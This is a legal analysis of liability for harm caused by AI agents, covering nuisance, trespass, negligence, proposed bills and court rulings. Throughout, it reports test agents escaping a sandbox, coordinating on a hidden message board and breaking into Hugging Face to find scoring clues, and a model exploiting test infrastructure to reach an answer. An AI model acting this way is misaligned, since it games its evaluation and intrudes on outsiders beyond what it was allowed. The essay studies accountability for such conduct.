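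In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to help end the state's opioid crisis, which he blamed partly on the company's misleading marketing. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that selling a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it, and that nuisance law could make a manufacturer liable forever.

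The second reason doesn't apply to a developer that runs its own agents. OpenAI owned the computers, chose the tasks and could switch everything off, so it was more like the owner of a smoking factory than a drug company whose pills are already in people's homes. That control would also make an injunction practical. The first reason is still a problem, because Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its machines is a private right.

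Ohio's Supreme Court rejected the theory in 2024 on narrower grounds. Two counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even those seeking abatement instead of damages.

In a state with such a statute, an AI developer would want to argue that its model is a service to defeat a products liability claim, but that it is a product to defeat a nuisance claim. Florida faces a milder version of this conflict because it has pleaded both that ChatGPT is a product and that distributing it is a nuisance. However, claimants may plead alternative theories, and Oklahoma's and Ohio's rulings don't bind Florida's courts.

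Other courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. This is the most useful precedent for the nonprofits, because it comes from their own state and the companies' knowledge was central to the ruling. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a nuisance claim by Huntington, West Virginia, and its county against three opioid distributors.

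Nuisance claims have also produced large settlements without final rulings. Two other drug companies settled with Oklahoma for $355 million before the 2019 trial, and the state kept that money even though it eventually lost. Johnson & Johnson and three distributors later agreed to pay up to $26 billion nationally. Nuisance was a leading claim in those cases, and uncertainty about how courts would rule pushed the companies to settle, since a single adverse verdict could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and thousands of local governments were waiting to sue. Such pressure depends on a large, visible harm like the hundreds of thousands of American deaths from opioids, and AI agents' break-ins have not killed anybody.

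Claims against social media companies are closer to Florida's case. In 2024 a federal judge in California let most of the school districts' nuisance claims proceed, while a state judge in Los Angeles dismissed similar claims. In March 2025 an Ontario judge refused to throw out school boards' claims for negligence and public nuisance because they were not certain to fail. A year later a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in civil penalties against Meta under the state's consumer protection statute. The verdict is not a precedent for nuisance, because the judge had reserved that claim for a separate phase without a jury. Meta's later $18 billion settlement suggests that social media companies, like opioid companies, may pay before appeal courts have agreed on the law.

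The American Law Institute agrees with the sceptics. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020) excludes public nuisance claims over dangerous products and calls the theory an "inapt vehicle" for them. The Institute reasons that products liability already has detailed rules about defects, warnings and causation, and that a claimant shouldn't be able to avoid them by calling a product a nuisance. This is a strong argument against Florida's tenth count, which covers the same conduct as its product claims. It is much weaker against a nuisance claim over the Hugging Face breach, because products liability doesn't cover a model that nobody has bought, so the claimant would not be avoiding its rules. The Restatement's section also deals with private claims for economic loss, and the Institute accepts in its commentary that statutes may give public officials wider powers.

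### Trespass to chattels

Someone commits trespass to chattels by intentionally interfering with another person's movable property, such as a car, a dog or a server, and causing harm. Lawyers rarely used the tort until the 1990s, when companies began using it against junk email and automated programs. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), two teenagers had used a computer to search for a telephone company's access codes, which tied up its lines. A California appeals court held that this could be a trespass. Software that tries one password after another until it gets in works in much the same way.

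The leading case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company's treatment of its staff to as many as 35,000 employees over nearly two years. Intel asked him to stop, tried to block the messages and then sued. California's Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. He had not broken through any security barrier, and his emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. The court did not count the time employees spent reading the messages, or the time technicians spent trying to block them, as harm to the computers.

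Intel's supporters had asked the court to treat a server like land, where entering without permission is a trespass even if it does no damage. The majority refused, so harm to a chattel means, roughly, that the item is in worse condition, is worth less, or was unavailable to its owner for a substantial time.

OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face fails this test by quoting the passage about technicians' time, since much of Hugging Face's loss was the cost of investigating and responding to the incident. A nonprofit's staff time can count as a loss under the UCL, but under *Hamidi* even the computer owner's staff time doesn't count if the computers were unharmed.

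Hugging Face probably meets the requirement, at least for the machines it had to rebuild. OpenAI's agents took full control of at least one of its machines, and an owner can no longer trust a machine that an intruder has controlled. For a company selling secure hosting, that loss of trust made the affected machines' condition worse. They were also presumably unavailable while Hugging Face rebuilt them. Records of how much computing power the agents used, and how long each machine was offline, would strengthen the claim.

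Other victims would find trespass harder to prove. Copying a private file leaves the original in place, so users whose files the agents copied would struggle to show harm to a chattel. They would have a stronger claim under CDAFA, California's computer crime statute, which covers taking data. Opening files on Australia's Medicare portal would also fail the *Hamidi* test unless the portal slowed down or needed repair. The Modal customer whose application the agents hijacked could argue that it temporarily lost control of its software, which is closer to the traditional tort.

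### Did OpenAI intend to interfere?

Trespass to chattels requires that the defendant intended to make contact with the item or knew that contact was substantially certain to result from its actions. The defendant need not have intended harm, and mistake is no excuse. Someone who mistakes a stranger's identical car for their own and drives it away has still interfered with it intentionally.

OpenAI's staff made no such mistake, because they never chose to connect to Hugging Face. They told the agents to hack, but only inside a test that OpenAI owned. The companies in the earlier cases about automated programs, by contrast, had deliberately sent their software to a particular website.

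Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was substantially certain of an intrusion. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and knew that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting into an outsider's computer, it should have expected about 20 intrusions. If the agents acted independently, the chance of none would be about 2 in a billion. But the Restatement warns against inferring intent from numbers like these, because any large business knows that some accident will happen somewhere. A railway that runs trains for long enough can be sure that somebody will die, but it doesn't intend the death. The commentary would limit the substantial-certainty rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim or a small, local group.

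Agents had already used leaked tokens on Hugging Face's site in May, which helps Hugging Face a little with that limit. If someone at OpenAI knew this before restarting the test on 7 July, they had reason to see Hugging Face as a specific potential victim rather than one among millions. But knowing that agents might return only means knowing of a risk, which usually proves carelessness or recklessness, not intent.

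The remaining route is to treat the agents' purpose as OpenAI's own, as if they were its employees. The agents plainly meant to get into Hugging Face's machines. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched the fictional target's. Under this approach, Claude's mistake would be like that of the driver in the wrong car, and Anthropic could not use it as a defence. No American court is known to have attributed an AI agent's intent to its developer in this way.

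## The case against relying on general liability law

Each of the theories above leaves some victims of AI agents without a remedy. Ramakrishnan and Weil would respond by changing tort law. Others doubt that lawsuits should be the main way to control AI, and would rely instead on contracts, safety rules set in advance or a compensation scheme.

### Letting the parties agree who pays

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that new technologies in America have often done well because the law limited their makers' tort liability. His examples include Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. Software developers have had similar protection without a statute. Tort law deals mostly with physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for a programmer. Developers therefore supply software "as is", on terms that disclaim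 nearly all liability. Manufacturers of physical goods did the same until courts stopped enforcing their disclaimers in the mid-twentieth century.

Ball expects this protection to weaken for AI and isn't sure it should survive. But he points out that judges, juries and scholars built strict products liability largely without legislation, and could do the same for AI. A related objection is that juries would set technical policy one accident at a time. One jury might find a coding agent defective because it deleted files without asking for approval, while another might find a rival agent defective because it asked so often that users stopped reading the requests. A developer that sells one product nationwide can't easily satisfy both juries.

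Under Ball's alternative, AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate a contract that priced the risk of each use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making a serious error. If the error would cost a florist $50,000, the expected loss is $50 a year, and the developer can easily cover it. If it would cost a hospital $20 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the developer would charge more or cover less. In return for joining the system, developers would get protection from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models' reliability and security.

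This might suit PocketOS, which chose its tools and could have bargained for cover against lost data, but Hugging Face signed no contract. Ball suggests that the contracts could also compensate third parties, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to a stranger. A commenter on his essay points out that the terms people would accept depend on what they could win in court without a contract. If strangers had no tort claim, a developer would not need to offer them anything. A legislature could require a minimum payment to strangers, but it would then have to decide what strangers are owed, which tort law decides now. OpenAI also ran the July test for itself, so there was no customer contract that could include such a term.

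Ball still sees some role for judge-made law. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball drafted a statute meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance". The statute would also create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations.

### Setting the rules before the harm

OpenAI restarted its test on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Hugging Face could not sue over the attack before it happened, but a rule requiring live monitoring of hacking tests would have applied on the day of the restart.

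The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation tends to work better than liability when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability tends to work better when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does. Advanced AI fits both descriptions, which is one reason the debate is hard to settle.

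Liability can fail to deter harms larger than a developer can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a $200 million safeguard would reduce the chance of it by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected losses would fall by only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to install the safeguard. A regulator could require it. Ball agrees that liability is weak against such risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme costs. He suggests technical standards aimed at catastrophes, or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

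Members of Congress have proposed several rules of this kind. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. It also covers a hearing where Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a research group, recommended requiring evaluations while companies are still developing a model and using it internally. Such a requirement would cover the research model that products liability misses.

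Defenders of general liability law can reply that Congress has been slow. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted federal AI law by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. When AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, President Trump called them "morally binding". Companies can also capture a regulator, gaining so much influence over it that it protects them instead of the public, and the danger is greater when the companies have most of the expertise. But courts can be slow too, because they are limited to the cases that come before them, as the legal research group LawAI warned in an earlier statement to senators.

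Regulation and liability can also support each other. In many states, breaking a safety statute is enough to prove a breach of the duty of care, while obeying one doesn't prove that a company was careful. A monitoring rule would have made Hugging Face's negligence claim easier to prove. Regulation and liability stop supporting each other if developers get immunity in exchange for accepting the rules. Ball considers that exchange a plausible compromise, either under a central regulator or through industry best practices that would protect any company following them. If the rules or best practices proved too weak, the victims would bear the loss.

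### Paying victims without proof of fault

American states adopted workers' compensation in the early twentieth century, when injured workers often lost negligence suits against their employers. A worker hurt on the job receives fixed benefits without proving fault, and in return generally can't sue the employer.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, the legal scholar Kyle Logue proposes a similar federal scheme for physical injuries from AI, including self-driving vehicles, medical AI and robots. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for every such injury, however careful they had been. Officials would decide claims and set awards from a schedule covering pain as well as lost income. Victims would lose their state tort claims for the same injuries.

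Logue would use this approach only where three conditions hold. First, the company must be able to prevent the harm at a lower cost than anyone else who would change their behavior if they had to pay for it. Second, consumers must have little reason to protect themselves, which he thinks is generally true, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining accidents must be independent enough of one another to insure.

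The last condition rules out financial advice. If an AI adviser recommends sensible shares and the whole market falls by 30%, a no-fault scheme would make the company repay everyone at once. Logue would leave these losses to existing tort law and the special duties advisers owe their clients. He would still impose strict liability when the system fails to follow an instruction, such as by buying 10,000 shares for a customer who asked for 1,000.

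AI agents could make the same condition hard to meet even when the injuries are physical. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a single fault might lead agents to disrupt 200 hospitals on the same night. Insurers would then face the kind of correlated loss that led Logue to exclude financial advice. The scheme would also not compensate Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury.

Critics of fixed payments worry that they weaken deterrence. Suppose an injury costs the victim $1 million but the schedule pays $400,000. A $600,000 safeguard that was certain to prevent the injury would be worth its cost, yet a developer would reject it under the schedule. A developer that expected to pay full damages would install it. But many victims never sue, and some who do lose. If only one in four recovered the full $1 million, the developer would expect to pay $250,000 per injury, less than under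 the schedule. With these figures, the scheme weakens deterrence only if more than 40% of victims would have recovered full damages in court. This comparison leaves out punitive damages, which would make tort law a stronger deterrent. The scheme could make up for some of that difference by charging more to companies with bad safety records, as workers' compensation insurers do.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

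None of the bills and drafts below is known to have become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, requires knowledge or intent, which is a problem for both prosecutors and victims. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't consider charges over these hacks by AI agents under the present statute. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks only the first company whose agents carried out such a hack can say it didn't know they could.

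Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the statute, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

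The test for developers is close to negligence, although Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design. This test would remove the main obstacle to a claim like Hugging Face's under the anti-hacking law, because Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The statute already counts the cost of responding to an attack and restoring systems as a loss, so Hugging Face would also avoid disputes over pure economic loss in negligence and over staff time in trespass. Campaign groups could argue that a violation was an "unlawful" practice under California's UCL. But new liability rules normally apply only to later conduct, and Congress can't make past conduct criminal, so the bill would probably come too late for the July breach. Prison would also be a severe penalty for carelessness, even if someone "should have known" something.

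At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm called the common law flexible enough for new situations, but Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. If the final text covers internal tests and financial loss, Hugging Face would no longer need to argue about OpenAI's monitoring or about whether hacking tests are abnormally dangerous.

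An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would strengthen products liability. Sen. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Private claimants, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could then sue over defective design or missing warnings, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Classifying AI systems as products would settle a major dispute in cases like the Raines' suit against OpenAI. Hugging Face would still have to explain how a model that nobody had bought could be a defective product, unless the bill's definitions covered internal use.

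Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, goes further in some ways. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, covering financial harm as well as injury. Claimants wouldn't have to propose a safer design if the existing one were "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, nearly the opposite of Ball's approach. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would similarly void business-to-business contracts that shift liability from the most advanced developers to others.

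### Bills that would protect developers

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 to shield developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. NBC News reports that the professional would ultimately be responsible for the advice, and the shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct by the developer. A patient harmed by a doctor's use of AI could therefore lose negligence and products liability claims against the developer, but keep a malpractice claim against the doctor. The bill wouldn't affect claims over the Hugging Face breach, because no professional was using the agents to serve a client.

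A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum proposes a broader shield. Under it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. This would block many claims over crimes committed with a chatbot's help, but not claims over an agent that breaks into a computer when no human wrongdoer is involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough for the administration to rely on.

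### Federal override of state law

Nearly all the theories above come from state law, which Congress can override, or preempt. A House draft released in June 2026 by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The two sponsors developed it into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July.

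A few words can determine whether such a clause blocks lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred negligence and strict liability claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not bar tort claims. Negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI development, so a damages claim by Hugging Face would probably have survived the June wording. That wording would have been much more likely to block a judge's order under the UCL to freeze development.

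Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is more explicit about such orders. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on the most advanced AI, such as California's, New York's and Illinois's, but leave child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The threshold, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

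The draft would do the most damage to suits that seek to stop AI development. The four nonprofits' claims about superintelligence rest almost entirely on catastrophic risk, as does part of Florida's request for an injunction. LASST's suit might survive, because LASST seeks to stop OpenAI from breaking into computers, not to make it suspend a model. Ordinary damages claims might survive too, but claimants in negligence cases could lose a useful source of evidence, the safety policies that state laws now require developers to publish. Outside evaluators' reports could replace some of that evidence, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so a jury might have less reason to trust them.

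*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything it wanted in law. Cimino also called the override wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. A clause preserving state tort and consumer protection claims, including claims for injunctions, would remove most of the threat to the theories above.

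## Does an agent's autonomy free its developer from responsibility?

A company sued over an AI agent's conduct can argue that no person chose that conduct, as OpenAI says of the Hugging Face breach. How much this argument helps depends on the legal theory. It is a serious obstacle to a trespass claim, which requires intent, and it can defeat a negligence claim if the harm was unforeseeable. Under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, the claimant must show that the activity was foreseeably dangerous, but not that anyone could have predicted what the agent would do. A judge deciding whether a practice is unfair under California's Unfair Competition Law can focus on the practice and its effects.

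A developer sued for negligence can argue that, because the agent acted autonomously, nobody could have foreseen the harm. It can also argue that the agent's choice was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent and unexpected that the law stops holding earlier wrongdoers responsible for what follows.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) reports that AI companies often claim they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) similarly describes systems that act in ways nobody programmed and that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee. Both descriptions are fair, but whether they excuse anyone depends on how precisely a company has to foresee a harm before it must guard against it.

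### The kind of harm or the exact path

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that a court deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care should ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. People know that an agent making medical decisions can injure patients, so on this view the developer would owe a duty even if nobody could have predicted this particular mistake.

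Foreseeability comes up three times in an American negligence case. A judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding proximate cause, that is, whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness.

Judges have disagreed about the first of these for a century. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty to the public at large, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote.

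The states still differ on duty. Abungu reports that Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty, while those of Iowa and Nebraska presume one but may set it aside for policy reasons. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. That approach worries him most, because a judge who accepts that the hospital agent's error was unpredictable can end the case before a jury hears it.

He would have such courts treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend) as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. In states that presume a duty, he would let courts set it aside only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The developer could still persuade the jury that it was careful or that the harm was too remote.

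Abungu's main justification is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simple decision trees or fixed rules, which people can inspect, but they prefer methods that perform better even though they are harder to understand. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer specifies what earns a reward and lets the model find its own way to get it. He thinks a company that gives up control this way shouldn't be able to get a case dismissed because its system was unpredictable.

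This somewhat overstates the choice. A decision tree can't write software or manage a hospital's schedule, so for many tasks the only realistic alternative is to build no agent at all. His argument then closely resembles Weil's case for strict liability. It still adequately supports his fairly modest reform, which only gets the case to a jury.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that liability for unforeseeable harm can't make anyone more careful, since nobody takes precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that the prospect of liability might encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent.

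A bigger gap in Abungu's proposal is that it leaves the rules on proximate cause unchanged. He acknowledges that a claimant can lose at that stage because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and the developer of the hospital agent would argue exactly that. Weil would have courts take a broad view of foreseeability at this stage too. Abungu trusts juries to be fair to both sides, and he may be right, but his reform only postpones the argument over exactly how the harm came about.

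### An agent that hacks a stranger to pass a test

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't apply to Hugging Face. California, where OpenAI is based, already takes a similar approach to duty in negligence cases generally. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a man died when his pickup hit a truck that had stopped beside a freeway. The California Supreme Court asked whether stopping there was the kind of conduct that could lead to a collision, and didn't require the truck's driver to have foreseen this particular collision.

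Whether the July attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a hidden message board and break into Hugging Face to look for clues to a test's scoring. It was obviously foreseeable if described only as "AI causing harm", but a description that broad would make almost any harm foreseeable. The useful description lies between the two, and courts have no formula for finding it.

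The American Law Institute's current Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. If OpenAI was careless, it was because agents trained to hack might escape a weakly monitored sandbox and enter other computers without authorization. The attack on Hugging Face was a harm of that kind, regardless of the agents' motive or how they coordinated. Live monitoring would have guarded against it even if no one had predicted the message board.

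The next question is when a reasonable developer would have recognised that risk. The warnings Abungu collected before the breach include papers suggesting that agents might override their guardrails, and a 2024 United Nations report that mentioned losing control of autonomous agents. But the warnings about hacking mostly concern criminals who use agents to break into systems, not agents that do so on their own.

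OpenAI had closer evidence from its own testing. In September 2024 it reported that its o1 model, given a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start, found a misconfigured interface on the testing computers and used it to get the answer another way. This happened inside OpenAI's own systems and did no damage, but it showed that a model might attack the systems running a test when it could not complete it as intended.

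Reasonable jurors could therefore disagree about whether a typical developer should have expected an attack on an outsider in early 2026. OpenAI's position was weaker when it restarted the test on 7 July, because its agents' earlier escape and server takeover had already shown it many of the steps such an attack would need.

Anthropic's break-ins, including the one in January, were easier to foresee. Someone who sets up a hacking exercise and leaves it connected to the internet can expect the hacker to attack a real computer by mistake, much as someone who opens a shooting range without a backstop can expect stray bullets.

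Since OpenAI identified its agents publicly on 21 July, developers of hacking agents have had no good argument that their agents' attacks are unforeseeable. The disclosure also raises the level of care that the Hand test requires of them. But it shouldn't be held against a developer for earlier conduct.

Agents will keep finding new methods. An agent that can't find a flaw in a company's software might phone an employee, pretend to be the boss and ask for a password. Because the method would be new but the kind of harm familiar, a court following the Restatement should treat the harm as foreseeable. If the agent instead paid someone to break into a data centre and a guard was hurt, the harm would be bodily injury rather than lost data, and the developer would have a much better argument that it was unforeseeable.

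Liability also depends on how closely the harm is connected to the original carelessness. Hugging Face was a more likely victim than Mrs Palsgraf, since OpenAI's agents had already used its site to look for answers. But a jury might find a hospital's loss too remote if its software stopped working because it relied on a Hugging Face server.

### When the agent's choice is said to break the chain

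A superseding cause is usually another person's act or a natural event. The law treats an AI agent as a tool, and a tool's operation doesn't normally relieve its user of responsibility. A developer who raised this defense would have to persuade the court that the agent's decision resembles a stranger's.

A later event doesn't relieve a careless defendant of liability when that event is part of the risk the defendant should have guarded against. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a poorly protected roadworks site. His car hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable, because a proper barrier should have prevented a car from entering the site.

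An agent's decision to leave OpenAI's sandbox is hard to describe as an independent event, because the sandbox was meant to keep that decision from having any effect. The Florida anthrax case supports this view, since even a thief's deliberate crime didn't remove the duty to guard against it.

A developer has a better argument against responsibility when another person makes an important choice after the developer has finished its work. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and trains it to steal from bank accounts. The developer can blame that person, but might still be liable if it should have expected the misuse and could reasonably have prevented it.

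### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has barred one version of the developer's argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

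Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also defines AI as machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that may affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition clearly covers an agent that breaks into a server.

This statute creates no claim of its own, so a claimant must still prove every element of negligence, products liability or another theory. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) made the same point, and said there were no examples of defendants successfully using the autonomy defence. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed argument in *Moffatt*, so the legislature was barring the defence before it became common.

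Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, linked it to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they worried that courts might bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. A California Legislature floor analysis says that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

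The final text preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity." OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the agents acted by themselves, but it can argue that it took reasonable care and that no reasonable company would have expected what happened. The two arguments use many of the same facts, so the section may change few results. Its main effect is to make the dispute about what the company knew and did.

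Superseding cause is a difficult case because California treats it as an affirmative defence, and the section preserves "other" affirmative defences. But if the only later event was the agent's own decision, the defendant is in effect raising the autonomy defence that the section forbids, and a judge should reject it. A defendant could still argue that an outsider's unforeseeable interference broke the chain of causation.

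LASST relies on the section in its suit against OpenAI, but the break-in happened to Hugging Face, and LASST's own loss is staff time. OpenAI might argue that the agents didn't cause a harm "to the plaintiff", an argument that would not work if Hugging Face were the one suing.

### Google's AI summaries in German courts

A German court has answered a similar question about whose words an AI system produces. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two publishing companies. Google's search page had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to one company's name. The AI summary then answered that the company was indeed known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscriptions. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses.

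Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the material in its own words and asserted connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court reasoned that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court didn't require anyone at Google to have written, read or approved the text.

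The court also noted that accepting Google's argument might leave the publishers with nobody to sue unless the illegality was obvious, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over accusations those sites had never made. People harmed by an agent would face the same problem if its developer could disclaim responsibility for whatever the agent decided to do.

Google said users could check the links. The court replied that the summary read as a complete answer and would be much less useful if people had to verify it every time. The publishers had complained on 2 February, but a similar summary still appeared on 10 February.

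The ruling settles little about damages because it is an interim injunction, and the German rule the court applied lets a claimant stop an unlawful interference without proving fault. Google is set to appeal, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

Another German court took a different view four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume group complained about AI-generated results that concerned imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected the company's trade mark and unfair competition claims because users understand such text as a summary of other websites, and Google only provides the technical framework. The two courts' descriptions of Google's role conflict, although the rulings themselves don't directly conflict because the claims were different.

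Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the Munich view, and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He doesn't mention the Berlin ruling. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

The Munich reasoning suits agents well because it depends on control. When an agent breaks into a server, its developer can't claim, as Google did, to be passing on a third party's work. But attributing a false sentence to a company doesn't establish that the company intended or carelessly caused a break-in, and most damages claims would still require intent or carelessness.

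### Dividing the blame

Several parties may share responsibility for an agent's conduct. Under comparative fault, the usual American approach, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's own share. The agent can't receive a share because it is not a legal person. If a jury could assign the agent 40% of the blame, nobody would pay that 40% of the damages in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

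Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more structured method that starts with the record of what the user and the agent did. It distinguishes between a person using AI as a simple tool, a person and an agent working towards the person's goal, and "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. A court would ask four questions about the step that caused the harm:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
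2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated role and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

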